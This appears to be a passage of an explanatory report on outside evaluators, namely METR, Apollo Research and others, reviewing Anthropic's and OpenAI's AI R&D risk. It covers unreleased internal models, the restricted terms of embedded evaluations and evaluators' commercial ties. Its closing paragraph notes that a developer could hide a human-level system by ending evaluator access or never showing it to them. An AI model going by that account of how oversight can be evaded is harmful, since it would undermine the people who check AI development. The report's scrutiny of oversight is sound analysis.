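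Even so, the public learned things that Anthropic had not made clear. METR concluded that the company's August risk report understated how much its progress was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

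The Indian Express reports that METR also revealed that Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that much harder to believe. Rivals also learned that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up and thought AI was probably responsible for most of it.

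OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will each study particular safety questions. A safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that there were no established standards for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

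In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

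Evaluators may also depend on the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the whole effort may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI.

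Both companies joined these programmes voluntarily. A developer that wanted to hide human-level AI could end its evaluators' access or leave the new system out of their next assessment. The evaluators could announce that they had lost access, but they might have no way of knowing about a system the company had never shown them.
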